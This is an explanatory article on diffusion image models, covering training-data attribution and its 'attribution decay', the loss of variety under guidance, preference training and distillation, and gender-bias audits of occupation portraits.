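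Dai and Gifford built each generator as an ensemble of diffusion models, each trained on its own selection of the units, so that they could remove a unit without training a new model. Retraining without each unit would take 744 new models for 744 artists. At every denoising step, the ensemble averages its members' noise estimates. To remove a unit, the researchers switch off every member that trained on it and generate the picture again with the rest.

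The selections have to overlap in a particular way, so that switching off the members that saw one unit never removes another unit as well. Four members are enough for six units:

| Unit | Members that train on it |
|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 |
| B | 1 and 3 |
| C | 1 and 4 |
| D | 2 and 3 |
| E | 2 and 4 |
| F | 3 and 4 |

Removing unit A means switching off members 1 and 2. Members 3 and 4 were not trained on A, but together they were trained on all five other units. An earlier version of the study, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), reports that most ensembles had 22 members, each trained on about half the training set. There are 705,432 ways to choose 11 members out of 22, far more than the largest training set required.

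The researchers then compare the original picture $y$ with each picture $y_{-i}$ made without unit $i$. The largest difference is the counterfactual radius:

$$\mathrm{CR}(y)=\max_i\; d(y,\,y_{-i})$$

The difference $d$ was measured in two ways: by comparing pixels, after scaling all pictures to the same size, and by comparing OpenCLIP embeddings, which depend more on what a picture shows. For the ensemble trained on public-domain art by 744 artists, each generated picture has 744 alternatives, and the radius is the largest $d$ between that picture and any alternative.

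### A smaller radius with more pictures

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on 256 to 162,770 pictures from seven datasets, including handwritten digits, clothes, celebrity portraits and paintings. The unit was a single picture in 16 ensembles, a person in six and an artist in two. They averaged the radius over 25 to 100 generated pictures for each ensemble.

The average radius shrank as the training set grew, roughly as an inverse power law, so multiplying the number of pictures by ten always divides the radius by about the same factor. Dai and Gifford call this attribution decay. The fitted law accounts for 85 per cent of the variation between ensembles ($R^2=0.85$) when the radius is based on pixels and 59 per cent when it is based on meaning. The trend is more impressive because the radius is the largest difference made by leaving out any one unit, and a larger training set usually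 has more units that could make a big difference.

They tested several other explanations for the decline, and the radius still fell by both measures each time.

| Possible explanation | Test | Training sets compared |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off members produces the effect | Train 1,282 single models from scratch: two on all the pictures and 1,280 with one picture missing | 256 and 1,024 digits |
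| The effect disappears when the model takes prompts | Train ensembles that take text prompts | 712 to 162,770 celebrity portraits |
| One unit is a smaller share of a larger set | Divide every training set into 96 units, so that each omission removes about 1 per cent | 256 to 8,192 digits |
| Models see each picture in a larger set fewer times | Train for the same number of passes (epochs) through the data | 10,627 and 162,770 celebrity portraits |

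The check with retrained models matters most, because switching off members to remove a unit leaves a smaller ensemble than retraining without that unit would, as Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) point out in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* Members trained on different halves of a large collection probably agree better than members trained on different halves of a small one, so it would matter less which members remain. The radius could shrink for that reason alone. The 1,282 retrained models rule this out only for collections of up to 1,024 digits.

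The evidence for artists is thinner than the evidence for single pictures. In one example, an ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks made a picture whose nearest match was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Leaving out Campin's works changed the picture a great deal. An ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks made a picture whose nearest match was a landscape by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones, and leaving out Jones's works hardly changed it. But these two ensembles are the only ones built to leave out whole artists, and their training sets differ in more than size. The smaller set consists of faces from museum art, averaging fewer than two pictures per artist, and its ensemble made noticeably blurry pictures.

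The artist ensembles also took no prompts, so nobody asked them for a landscape in the style of Thomas Jones. Such a prompt would probably make the picture depend much more on Jones's paintings.

A radius of exactly zero is practically impossible when pixels can take any value, because tiny numerical differences always remain. Dai and Gifford therefore trained an ensemble on digits made only of pure black and pure white pixels. Of the 3,731 pictures it generated, 14 stayed identical whatever they left out. They left out the training digits in 190 random groups of about 316 each. The ensemble's 20 members form exactly 190 pairs, one for each group, so each omission switched off only two members, compared with about half in the other ensembles. The 14 digits show that unattributable pictures exist, but their share, 0.4 per cent, can't be used to estimate how common they would be elsewhere.

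### How often the nearest picture is the wrong one

People who suspect copying usually compare the generated picture with the original. Dai and Gifford tested an automatic version of this, which attributes each generated picture to the most similar unit in the training set. They removed that unit, generated the picture again and looked for its nearest match in the full training set. If the match was still the removed unit, they counted the attribution as false, because the model could produce something that resembles the unit without having been trained on it.

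This count needs a correction, because removing any unit can change the nearest match by accident. Let $p_1$ be the share of pictures whose match stays the same after the matched unit is removed, and $p_2$ the share whose match stays the same after a random other unit is removed. The false attribution rate is

$$\mathrm{FAR}=\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

with values above 1 counted as 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the match survives its own removal for 45 pictures out of 100 and the removal of a random unit for 50. The rate is then 0.9. The formula assumes that accidental changes are about equally likely whether the attribution was right or wrong.

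The rate rose with the size of the training set. The clearest evidence comes from two series of 62 ensembles, one trained on digits and the other on clothes, where it rose almost continuously but at different speeds. In Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, Paul Melcher, who has worked in image licensing for more than 20 years, interprets the results as approaching a rate of 1. On his interpretation, the nearest match is almost never the cause when there are tens of thousands of training pictures.

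Even with small training sets, resemblance was a weak guide to which training pictures most influenced a generated one. In the 2024 version, Dai and Gifford trained on 384 pictures. For each of 1,024 generated pictures, they listed the eight most similar training pictures and the eight whose removal changed the generated picture most. The two lists shared at least one picture in 272 cases when the effect of removal was measured with the ensemble and in 283 when it was measured with retrained models, compared with 159 expected by chance.

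Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, found one reason for this by estimating the influence of training pictures at each denoising step. Pictures with a negative influence, which steer the model away from its final result, increasingly resembled that result as denoising went on. In one case, once denoising had determined that the image would show a horse, pictures of horses were among the strongest negative influences.

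### The photograph that occurs twice

In the false attribution rate, "false" means only that the model does not need the unit. For example, if a model has memorised a photograph that occurs twice in its training set, it may not need one of the copies.

| Left out | Still in the training set | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Both copies | The photograph |
| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | The photograph |
| Copy 2 | Copy 1 | The photograph |
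| Both copies | Neither | Something else |

The counterfactual radius uses only the first three rows, and it is zero. By Dai and Gifford's definition the output is therefore unattributable, even though it copies a training picture and would not exist without the pair. Philosophers call this overdetermination. When two causes are each sufficient, neither is necessary, so removing either one alone doesn't change the outcome.

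Copies produced by real models come close to this case. Most of the photographs that researchers extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in its training data. If a caption goes with 100 near-identical portraits, the ideal denoiser returns their mean, and removing one portrait leaves that mean practically unchanged. Switching off ensemble members would not help, because the rest would still have been trained on many copies.

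Dai and Gifford caution that very large models sometimes output near-copies of their training pictures, which might be attributable despite the scale. But a copy of a heavily duplicated picture can pass their test. They propose guaranteeing unattributable output by generating pictures until one has a small enough radius. If each picture counts as its own unit, that filter would let through a memorised portrait with 100 duplicates.

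Dai and Gifford suspect that attribution decays because many pictures share the same features, so the others can make up for any one that is left out. If so, removing duplicates from training data, which usually reduces copying, might also make generated pictures easier to attribute. Pictures can be redundant without being exact copies. Dai and Gifford had removed identical digits before the experiment that produced the 14 unattributable ones, but thousands of handwritten sevens look much alike.

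Their 2024 version states that the analysis doesn't cover removing several sources together. The ensembles are also badly suited to this, because removing one unit leaves 11 of 22 members, removing two leaves five or six on average, and removing a handful would usually leave none.

Methods that score each training picture's influence separately and add up the scores for a group have the same problem. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) criticises such sums for ignoring interactions between examples and counting near-duplicates several times. In the example of the two copies, a sum of leave-one-out scores undercounts instead, because each copy scores zero. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a term for each pair of examples, and its estimates matched the effects of retraining without whole groups much better than those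 of earlier influence methods.

### What counts as a unit

Dai and Gifford allow any division of the training data into units. If the whole training set is one unit, attribution always succeeds, but the answer is useless. They ask whether a finer division would also work and, since attribution decayed for both people and artists, conclude that the units would have to be larger than a single person or artist.

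They argue that other researchers keep publishing successful attribution methods because most of them test the methods by removing a large amount of influential data at once. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues at Sony AI ran such a test in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (2026). They generated 20 pictures with a model and listed the 2 per cent of training pictures that seemed most influential for each. They removed all of these, up to 40 per cent of the data, retrained the model and generated the 20 pictures again from the same noise. For comparison, they also removed pictures at random. Their method, MUCS, makes a copy of the model unlearn the generated picture and then checks which training pictures the copy has become worse at denoising.

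The table gives the chance that a picture changes more after the targeted removal than after the random one, averaged over four measures of similarity. A value of 0.5 means the method does no better than random choice.

| How the researchers chose the pictures to remove | CIFAR10 | ArtBench10 (paintings) | COCO (captioned photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUCS | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Resemblance in CLIP features | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
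| Resemblance in DINOv2 features | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Removing 40 per cent of the training data at random left the generated pictures very similar, which agrees with Dai and Gifford. Removing a selected group of training pictures changed the output, so some training pictures have far more influence than others. On CIFAR10, the most influential 2 per cent is 1,000 pictures for each output, and probably no single one of them is necessary. Choosing training pictures by their resemblance to the output also did better than chance, so resemblance can help to find an influential group even when it fails to identify a single cause.

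Artistic style may be one of the larger units Dai and Gifford have in mind. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) estimated the influence of whole groups of training images, including styles in Stable Diffusion, by making the model unlearn each group. This identified the main contributing groups more reliably than measuring similarity did.

*What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* presents an exact method for removing sets of artists, but only from models built for the purpose. Murata and colleagues start from a base model and train a separate add-on for each source, such as one artist's portfolio. The model weights the add-ons according to the prompt, and any set of sources can be removed by leaving out their add-ons. This lets the researchers identify which sources are necessary for an image and which can replace each other. Removing a source mainly changed the images that had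 relied on it. However, the method cannot remove anything the base model had already learned, and the artists in the experiments were invented.

### The dispute over what this means for artists

The largest training set in the study had 162,770 pictures, while some commercial models train on about a billion, roughly 6,000 times as many. If the trend continues, most outputs of such models would depend even less on any single unit. But the trend concerns averages, and a lawsuit may concern one picture that a user requested with the artist's name. Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* therefore goes too far in calling the study bad news for artists who sue, on the grounds that it would make a direct causal link between a work and an output impossible to draw.

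Dai and Gifford see a possible legal defence in their result. A claim of copying usually requires evidence that the accused had access to the work, and they write that unattributability "ostensibly provides a refutation of access". The photograph that occurs twice shows a weakness in this defence, because a model trained without one copy but with the other has still had access to the work.

In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Gifford calls the models creative and says that companies should adopt the new techniques to show that their outputs are not derived from individual people or works. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, is more cautious in the same article. He says the paper gives reason to think that attribution will fail for the models that matter, so courts will need other ways to assess copying.

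In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, the artist Sarp Kerem Yavuz (2026) asked Dai whether a model could still draw something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* if its training data contained none of Hockney's paintings. Dai called this speculative but said it could if the data still contained traces of the painting, such as parodies. Dai also told Yavuz it was ironic that, if training on people's work is infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is". Yavuz does not think the findings excuse the training itself, and doubts that anyone will accept theft as harmless just because it happens on a large enough scale.

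Melcher argues that removing one file does not remove the work, which survives in reproductions, crops and descriptions. If an output is recognisably a particular painting, the information must have come from the training data. Kaptur nevertheless advises creators to stop relying on resemblance and to argue instead that generated pictures have destroyed the prices of licensed ones. Two US federal judges disagreed in June 2025 about whether such market harm should count.

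Melcher also concludes that a trained model holds no information about which pictures produced which output, so any record must be made before training. Serrà and colleagues' results contradict the first claim, since they identified influential groups in the training data of finished models. But they could search that data, which artists suing the developer of a closed model usually can't do.

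## The same prompt sampled many times

Dai and Gifford kept the starting noise fixed and changed the training data. When only the starting noise changes, and the model and prompt stay fixed, many recent models produce pictures that hardly differ, though each run ought to give a different one. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, sampled SDXL-Turbo and Flux.1 schnell, two models that generate a picture in very few steps, and got nearly the same cat each time.

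To measure how much pictures from the same prompt vary, one study generated four pictures for each of 553 short prompts and computed the Vendi score of each set from DINOv2 features. With four pictures, the score runs from 1 to 4. SDXL-Turbo averaged 2.00 and Flux.1 schnell 2.01, so a set of four was about as varied as two completely different pictures.

They then adjusted the noise while keeping the model and prompt fixed. Their method generates four pictures, scores how much they differ and how good they look, and works backwards through the model to find how each number in the noise affected those scores. It then changes the noise slightly and repeats, with a penalty that keeps the noise at its usual overall strength. The Vendi score rose to 4.00 for SDXL-Turbo and 2.75 for Flux.1 schnell. A score that predicts human preferences changed little, rising from 0.284 to 0.292 for SDXL-Turbo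 and falling from 0.304 to 0.293 for Flux.1 schnell.

The perfect Vendi score of 4.00 is less impressive than it looks, because the optimisation targeted the same DINOv2 features that the score uses. DreamSim, a separate measure of difference trained to agree with human judgement, rose from 0.262 to 0.457 for SDXL-Turbo, a large gain but far below the maximum of 1. Still, both models can clearly produce far more varied images than they usually do.

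Mode collapse means that a model produces only a few of the kinds of picture in its training data, so a low Vendi score alone doesn't prove it. Comparing one model before and after a change that narrows its output gives stronger evidence, and researchers have done this for guidance, preference training and distillation.

### What guidance is meant to do

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the standard form of guidance. During training, the computer blanks the caption of a random share of the pictures, so one network learns to denoise both with and without a prompt. During sampling, the computer combines the two predictions with the extrapolation formula given earlier for memorised prompts. Written with scores, the formula is

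$$s_\gamma(x\mid c)=\gamma\,s(x\mid c)+(1-\gamma)\,s(x)$$

where $s(x\mid c)$ is the score with prompt $c$, $s(x)$ is the score without it, and $\gamma$ is the guidance strength. At $\gamma=1$ the model simply follows the prompted prediction. Larger values push beyond it.

The score is the slope of the logarithm of the probability. Multiplying a logarithm by $\gamma$ raises the probability to the power $\gamma$, so the combined score belongs to the distribution

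$$p_\gamma(x\mid c)\;\propto\;p(x\mid c)^{\gamma}\,p(x)^{1-\gamma}$$

Guidance is supposed to sample from a sharpened distribution that favours pictures the prompt makes more likely.

Suppose that 70 per cent of a model's pictures for "a dog" show the dog outdoors and 30 per cent indoors, and that half of its pictures without a prompt are outdoor scenes. If each kind of picture is treated as a single outcome, a guidance scale of $\gamma=3$ gives outdoors a weight of $0.7^3/0.5^2=1.372$ and indoors a weight of $0.3^3/0.5^2=0.108$. The outdoor share is therefore $1.372/1.480$, or 93 per cent.

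The result also depends on the outdoor share without the prompt. The table gives the share after guidance for three cases, all starting from 70 per cent with the prompt.

| Guidance strength $\gamma$ | 50% outdoors without prompt | 70% outdoors without prompt | 90% outdoors without prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 84% | 70% | 38% |
| 3 | 93% | 70% | 14% |
| 5 | 99% | 70% | 1% |

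In the last column, guidance turns outdoor scenes from a majority into a small minority. Dogs there are mostly outdoors, but less often than things in general are, so indoor scenes distinguish the prompt. Guidance therefore doesn't always amplify the majority, and it may not do so when it changes the share of women among a model's portraits of scientists.

Guidance also reduces the variety within each kind of picture. If brightness follows a bell curve under the prompt and is spread almost evenly without it, guidance of strength $\gamma$ raises the curve to the power $\gamma$, which divides its standard deviation by $\sqrt{\gamma}$. A strength of 4, for example, halves the standard deviation.

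### Why samplers miss the sharpened distribution

The formula describes clean pictures, but the sampler works with noisy ones. At each step it combines the scores of two noised distributions, which gives a different result from sharpening the clean distribution and then adding noise. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) credits Yilun Du and others with first noticing the mismatch in 2023.

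The guided estimate differs from the best estimate for the sharpened distribution even at the first step, as an example with one-pixel pictures shows. The pixel is white (+1) in 70 per cent of pictures with the prompt and 50 per cent without it, and otherwise black (−1). At pure noise, the best estimates are the means, 0.4 with the prompt and 0 without it. With a guidance scale of $\gamma=3$, the guided estimate is $3\times0.4=1.2$, which is brighter than white. The sharpened distribution is 93 per cent white, so the best estimate for it is 0.85.

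Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, tracked this overshoot through the rest of sampling. They modelled the pictures that fit a prompt as several clusters, or modes, and all pictures as one broad cluster.

- While the noise is strong, guidance pulls every sample towards an exaggerated version of the prompt's mean, like the 1.2 in the pixel example.
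- As the noise falls, the samples separate into clusters. Each cluster has a region from which samples flow into it, and guidance doesn't remove the region of a weaker cluster. But the early pull has already moved most samples out of it, so few end there.
- Near the end, guidance draws the samples in each cluster closer together, and fine differences disappear.

They tested the account by using strong guidance in only some steps. For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", strong early guidance gave mostly rooms with large windows and cool colours, while weak early guidance gave more varied layouts. To test the last stage, they started from the same noise, disturbed it slightly midway and finished the pictures. With strong late guidance, the finished pictures of a futuristic city differed by a mean squared error of 0.0025, compared with 0.0103 under constant weak guidance. Each demonstration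 used a single prompt, so they illustrate the theory but are weak evidence of how large the effects usually are.

Pfrommer and colleagues also modelled the pictures for a prompt as several clusters and derived an exact formula for the guided distribution. In their model, guidance magnifies what sets each cluster apart and pulls samples towards the picture that would result from starting noise of zero everywhere. They tested this on the text-to-image model FLUX-Klein-9B, using 512 starting noises per test and prompts whose pictures split about evenly between two versions at $\gamma=1$, such as a subject facing left or right. As guidance increased, more of the pictures matched the zero-noise version.

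The other version never disappeared, though, even under strong guidance. Their theory predicts this limit. The sharpened distribution, by contrast, would keep moving towards one version as $\gamma$ grew, unless the split was the same with and without the prompt. However, their model assumes that all clusters have the same shape, which they call unrealistic.

Starting from all zeros gave badly flawed pictures, so Pfrommer and colleagues used ordinary noise with its coarse patterns removed. Harrington and colleagues found that their optimisation also changed mostly the coarse patterns. The two results suggest that the broad light and dark areas of the noise largely decide the layout, and that guidance reduces their influence on it.

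Guided pictures can still be atypical. In *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, Zhao and Schwing (2025) found in experiments with simple one-dimensional data that guidance pushes samples away from the boundary between classes, where a classifier would be uncertain. Pfrommer and colleagues cite a proof that, in a simple setting, stronger guidance moves samples to the edge of the prompted distribution instead of its most likely points. A guided picture of a dog may therefore look more distinctly like a dog than nearly any dog picture in the training data.

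### Training on preference scores

Guidance operates during sampling, but post-training changes the model's weights. Developers often use a reward model, a network that predicts how much people will like a picture for a given prompt, and train the generator to score higher. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, give the distribution that this training aims for:

$$\pi^*(x\mid c)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,c)}{\beta}\right)$$

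Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before post-training, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose the original model draws two looks equally often, and one scores 0.1 higher. With $\beta=0.1$, the higher-scoring look makes up 73 per cent of the pictures after post-training. With $\beta=0.02$ its share is 99.3 per cent, and as $\beta$ approaches zero only the highest-scoring picture is left.

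The penalty also weakens during training because it depends only on the images the model is currently producing. Once the model stops producing images with a particular look, the penalty no longer pushes it to produce them again.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe how the shares change if there is no penalty. Let $w_k$ be the share of look $k$ and $\bar r_k$ its average reward. Then

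$$\frac{dw_k}{dt}=w_k\left(\bar r_k-\bar r\right)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward over all the model's pictures. A look gains share whenever it scores above the average, which rises as better-scoring looks take over, so eventually only the best one survives. The reward model scores pictures one at a time. Its score for a portrait doesn't fall because the generator has already drawn a hundred like it.

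*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on FLUX.1 dev by comparing the original model with versions trained by several methods on the same reward model. The 3,200 test prompts each ask for a particular kind of face, artistic style, layout or lighting. Unlike repeated sampling, this tests whether a model produces variety when the prompts ask for it.

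| Model | Preference score | Style coverage | Face score (lower is more varied) | Layout spread | Variety of lighting and tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1 dev | 0.310 | 0.179 | 0.280 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.130 | 0.348 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.044 | 0.391 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.234 | 0.259 | 0.580 | 0.352 |

Flow-GRPO produced the highest preference score but lost about three quarters of the style coverage. With both Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, the model drew nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people, and it often ignored requests for black-and-white pictures. Other measures of quality also fell. Flow-GRPO reduced the model's accuracy in drawing requested objects from 0.663 to 0.517, so its higher preference score partly reflects fitting the metric rather than making better images.

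The reward model seems to be part of the problem. Chen and colleagues found that it scored smooth, glossy pictures highly even when the prompt asked for minimalism. But training on a reward doesn't always narrow a model. SRPO increased style coverage, though it did not raise the preference score. The benchmark comes from the same paper as a competing method, which did best on it, so an independent test would be useful.

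### What changes when developers speed a model up

In distillation, developers train a fast model to match a slower one in only a few denoising steps, often one to four. SDXL-Turbo and Flux.1 schnell were both made this way. People normally run SDXL-Turbo with guidance switched off, so guidance at sampling can't explain its repetitive output. But developers usually apply guidance to the slow model during distillation, and Pfrommer and colleagues point out that the fast model then inherits any skew from that guidance.

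*DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the colours of objects drawn by 14 fast models with those drawn by the slower models they replace. The prompts covered 48 objects in four wordings each, and each model drew 64 pictures per prompt. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, labelled the object's colour. The shift between a slow model and its fast replacement is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares of each colour. If the slow model draws 40 per cent of cars grey, 30 per cent red and 30 per cent blue, and the fast one draws 15, 55 and 30 per cent, the shift is 0.25.

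Two sets of 64 pictures from the same model differ by chance, so Yin and colleagues subtracted the difference expected by chance. The remaining shift ranged from 0.054 to 0.303, and was 0.254 for SDXL-Turbo and 0.203 for Flux.1 schnell. When human annotators labelled 1,000 pictures, the models covered ranked in the same order. Backgrounds shifted less than colours, and viewpoints hardly shifted.

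The direction of the shift depended on the method. SDXL-Turbo drew fewer grey objects and more warm-coloured ones than its slow counterpart, while Flux.1 schnell did the opposite. In some cases the fast model had as much variety as the slow one, but in different colours, which a Vendi score would not show.

Naming the colour in the prompt removed 74 to 90 per cent of the shift in the five models tested, so distillation mainly changed the colours that the models produce when the prompt doesn't name one. The study compared each fast model only with its slow counterpart, so it can't show whether the fast model's colours are closer to or further from those of real cars.

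### Whether one good picture is enough

Someone who asks for a picture of a dog generally wants one good picture rather than a fair sample of dogs. Ho and Salimans designed guidance for this purpose, deliberately giving up variety to improve the quality of each picture. A user who wants a particular colour can name it, and the DefaultShift results suggest that this usually works.

This is a good defence for a single illustration, but a weaker one for a designer who asks for four proposals and gets only two distinct ones. Longer prompts don't fully solve the problem either. With prompts averaging 67 words, Flux.1 schnell had a Vendi score of 1.79, and optimising the noise raised it to 2.32, so even detailed prompts left room for variety that the model didn't normally produce. More seriously, the preference-trained models sometimes failed to draw what the prompt explicitly asked for, which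 hurts even a user who wants only one picture.

The defence fails when people use the pictures as training data. In *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion*, Lee, Cha and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on a few real examples plus generated ones. Their more varied pictures gave a statistically significant gain in accuracy over ordinary samples. Yin and colleagues selected pictures from fast models so that the colours matched those of the slow model, which raised a classifier's accuracy by 4.3 percentage points overall and by 7.5 points for the group it recognised worst.

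Anyone who makes this defence also concedes that the output is not meant to mirror the training data. Each user may be satisfied with a picture even if millions of such pictures together vary far less than the photographs the model was trained on.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest way to increase variety is to turn guidance down. In principle, $\gamma=1$ gives the distribution the model learned for the prompt, but the pictures look worse and follow the prompt less closely, which is why people use guidance. Jin and colleagues instead start with weak guidance, strengthen it in the middle and weaken it again at the end. With an average strength of 9 and only ten runs of the denoiser per picture, their measure of variety rose from 1.08 to 1.22 and FID improved from 39.0 to 30.3. The gains were much smaller with 20 runs. At a strength of 3, the preference score fell slightly, from 0.894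 to 0.859, so the schedule mostly helps when guidance is strong and runs are few.

Other methods change the starting noise:

| Method | Effect on variety | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start with noise whose coarse patterns are stronger (Harrington and colleagues) | Vendi score from 2.00 to 2.14 for SDXL-Turbo and from 2.01 to 2.21 for Flux.1 schnell | Almost no extra time; slightly lower preference score for Flux.1 schnell |
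| Generate 64 candidates and keep four (an earlier method by Gaurav Parmar and others) | Vendi score of 2.77 for SDXL-Turbo and 2.47 for Flux.1 schnell | About 11 seconds for SDXL-Turbo; slightly lower preference scores |
| Optimise the noise (Harrington and colleagues) | Vendi score of 4.00 for SDXL-Turbo and 2.75 for Flux.1 schnell | Up to 150 rounds of 0.35 seconds for SDXL-Turbo, or 80 rounds of 1.1 seconds for Flux.1 schnell |

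Lee and colleagues save time by optimising only the denoiser's first estimate of each picture, which already shows the rough layout. Their method measures the variety of the whole set at once, whereas adding up the differences between pairs can miss that the pictures all vary in the same few ways. In a toy test with eight common and eight rare clusters, ordinary guidance lost all the rare ones and their method recovered them. Pushing harder for variety reduces fidelity somewhat, and one setting controls the balance.

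Remedies for the problems caused by preference training change the training. Chen and colleagues first learn a correction for the reward model's bias toward glossy pictures, then train the generator. Their version of FLUX.1 dev had a style coverage of 0.253, compared with 0.179 for the original model, and still raised the preference score from 0.310 to 0.343. Flow-GRPO scored well above that, at 0.367, but much of its score came from exploiting the reward model.

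*DiverseGRPO* instead groups the pictures made for one prompt by similarity and adds a bonus for those in small groups. It also penalises changes to the early denoising steps more heavily, because the first third of the steps accounts for about 66 per cent of the change in variety. At equal quality, this gave 13 to 18 per cent more variety than ordinary reward training. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* drops outlying samples from each training group, adds noise to the prompt's embedding and rewards differences within the group. At equal reward, it increased variety by 4 to 81 per cent, depending on the comparison.

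For fast, distilled models, Yin and colleagues generate up to 128 candidates and keep the 32 whose colours best match those of the slow model. This reduced the shift measured by human annotators by 10 to 35 per cent. Generating the extra candidates and the slow model's pictures uses up some of the time that distillation saved, so the method suits a dataset prepared in advance better than a live service.

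Yin and colleagues try to match the proportions of a reference model, whereas the methods that optimise noise only make pictures differ from one another. If 70 per cent of a model's training pictures of dogs were outdoors, four pictures chosen to be as different as possible may not reflect that share. Optimising noise can therefore recover kinds of picture that guidance suppressed but leave them too common or too rare.

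## Portraits of occupations

Deciding whether a kind of picture is too common or too rare requires a reference. Government labour statistics provide one for people at work, since they give the share of women in hundreds of jobs. Most audits of the people in generated pictures therefore ask models for portraits of occupations and count the men and women.

### Counting against the workforce

The best-known early audits date from 2023. Federico Bianchi and others prompted models with jobs and character traits. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), the resulting pictures exaggerated existing gender and racial disparities, and asking for the opposite of a stereotype helped little. Sasha Luccioni and others examined pictures of 150 occupations from Stable Diffusion and other models and found that men and white people dominated them.

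In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) had five open models draw 200 pictures of each of the 575 occupations on a list from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Prompts read "a person working as a carpenter", with variants that began with "someone" or "a colleague". One network located the people in each picture, and a vision-language model labelled each person female, male or unclear. It received only the cropped person, so the background could not influence the label. The researchers discarded pictures that showed no people or both men and women. On a test set of 229 pictures labelled by people, the vision-language model made one mistake.

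For most occupations, the models drew almost only men. Women appeared in about 1 per cent of the pictures of construction jobs and 96 per cent of the pictures of nursing jobs. The Bureau gives the share of women for 365 of the occupations, and men are the majority in 187 of these and women in 178. The table shows how often each model exaggerated that majority.

| Model | Male majority larger in the pictures (% of 187 jobs) | Female majority larger in the pictures (% of 178 jobs) |
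|---|---|---|
| Flux | 86 | 61 |
| Flux-Schnell | 88 | 63 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 85 | 53 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 79 | 42 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 82 | 41 |

If the models only exaggerated majorities, both columns would be high. The lower figures on the right suggest that the models also draw men by default. The count hides the worst cases of this because it treats any fall in the majority's share as a reduction of bias, even when a job that is 60 per cent women in the workforce is all men in the pictures.

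Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, measured the gaps for fewer jobs. They made 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion, using five wordings per occupation, and 76.4 per cent of the pictures showed men. Women make up almost exactly half of the US workforce in these occupations when each occupation is weighted equally.

| Model | Men in the pictures (%) | Average shortfall of women, all 20 jobs (points) | Average shortfall, ten traditionally female jobs (points) |
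|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0 | 27.1 | 41.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3 | 27.6 | 39.8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0 | 31.2 | 45.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1 | 20.4 | 26.0 |

The largest gap, 62 percentage points, was for social workers. In the US, 82 per cent of social workers are women, but women made up only about a fifth of the social workers that Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL drew. Women are 48 per cent of US scientists but appeared in only 1 to 18 per cent of the pictures of scientists, depending on the model.

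Newer models did not consistently match the workforce more closely. Stable Diffusion XL did worse than its predecessors, although the researchers ran it at 512 by 512 pixels, a quarter of the area it was designed for. About 45 per cent of the teachers and social workers drawn by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium were men, a large improvement, but 98 per cent of its pilots were men, up from between 80 and 88 per cent in the earlier models. In a small trial with 20 pictures per job, OpenAI's GPT-image-1 drew 80 per cent of programmers as men, compared with 97 to 100 per cent for the open models, and drew all construction workers as men.

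### How far to trust the counts

The two audits disagree about nurses. Gupta and Brown found that 35 to 42 per cent of the nurses were men, in a job that is 87 per cent women, so the models drew too few women. The other audit found 96 per cent women, which is too many. Both audits included Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which drew 42 per cent men in Gupta and Brown's audit. The other audit's 96 per cent is an average over five models, so Stable Diffusion 3 Medium must have drawn at least 80 per cent women for nursing jobs there, even if the other four models drew only women.

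The prompts and settings differed, but the classifiers may explain more of the disagreement. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a face-analysis program, and one of them checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 48. In a sample like theirs, DeepFace would label only about 12 of those 50 pictures "woman". If both mistakes were women labelled as men, it mislabelled two of 14 women, and such errors would inflate the count of men in every job. The vision-language model uses the whole person, including clothing, so it could instead mislabel a man as a woman because he is wearing a nurse's uniform. Both programs only estimate how a viewer would perceive an invented person, and the gender counts in both audits include only men and women.

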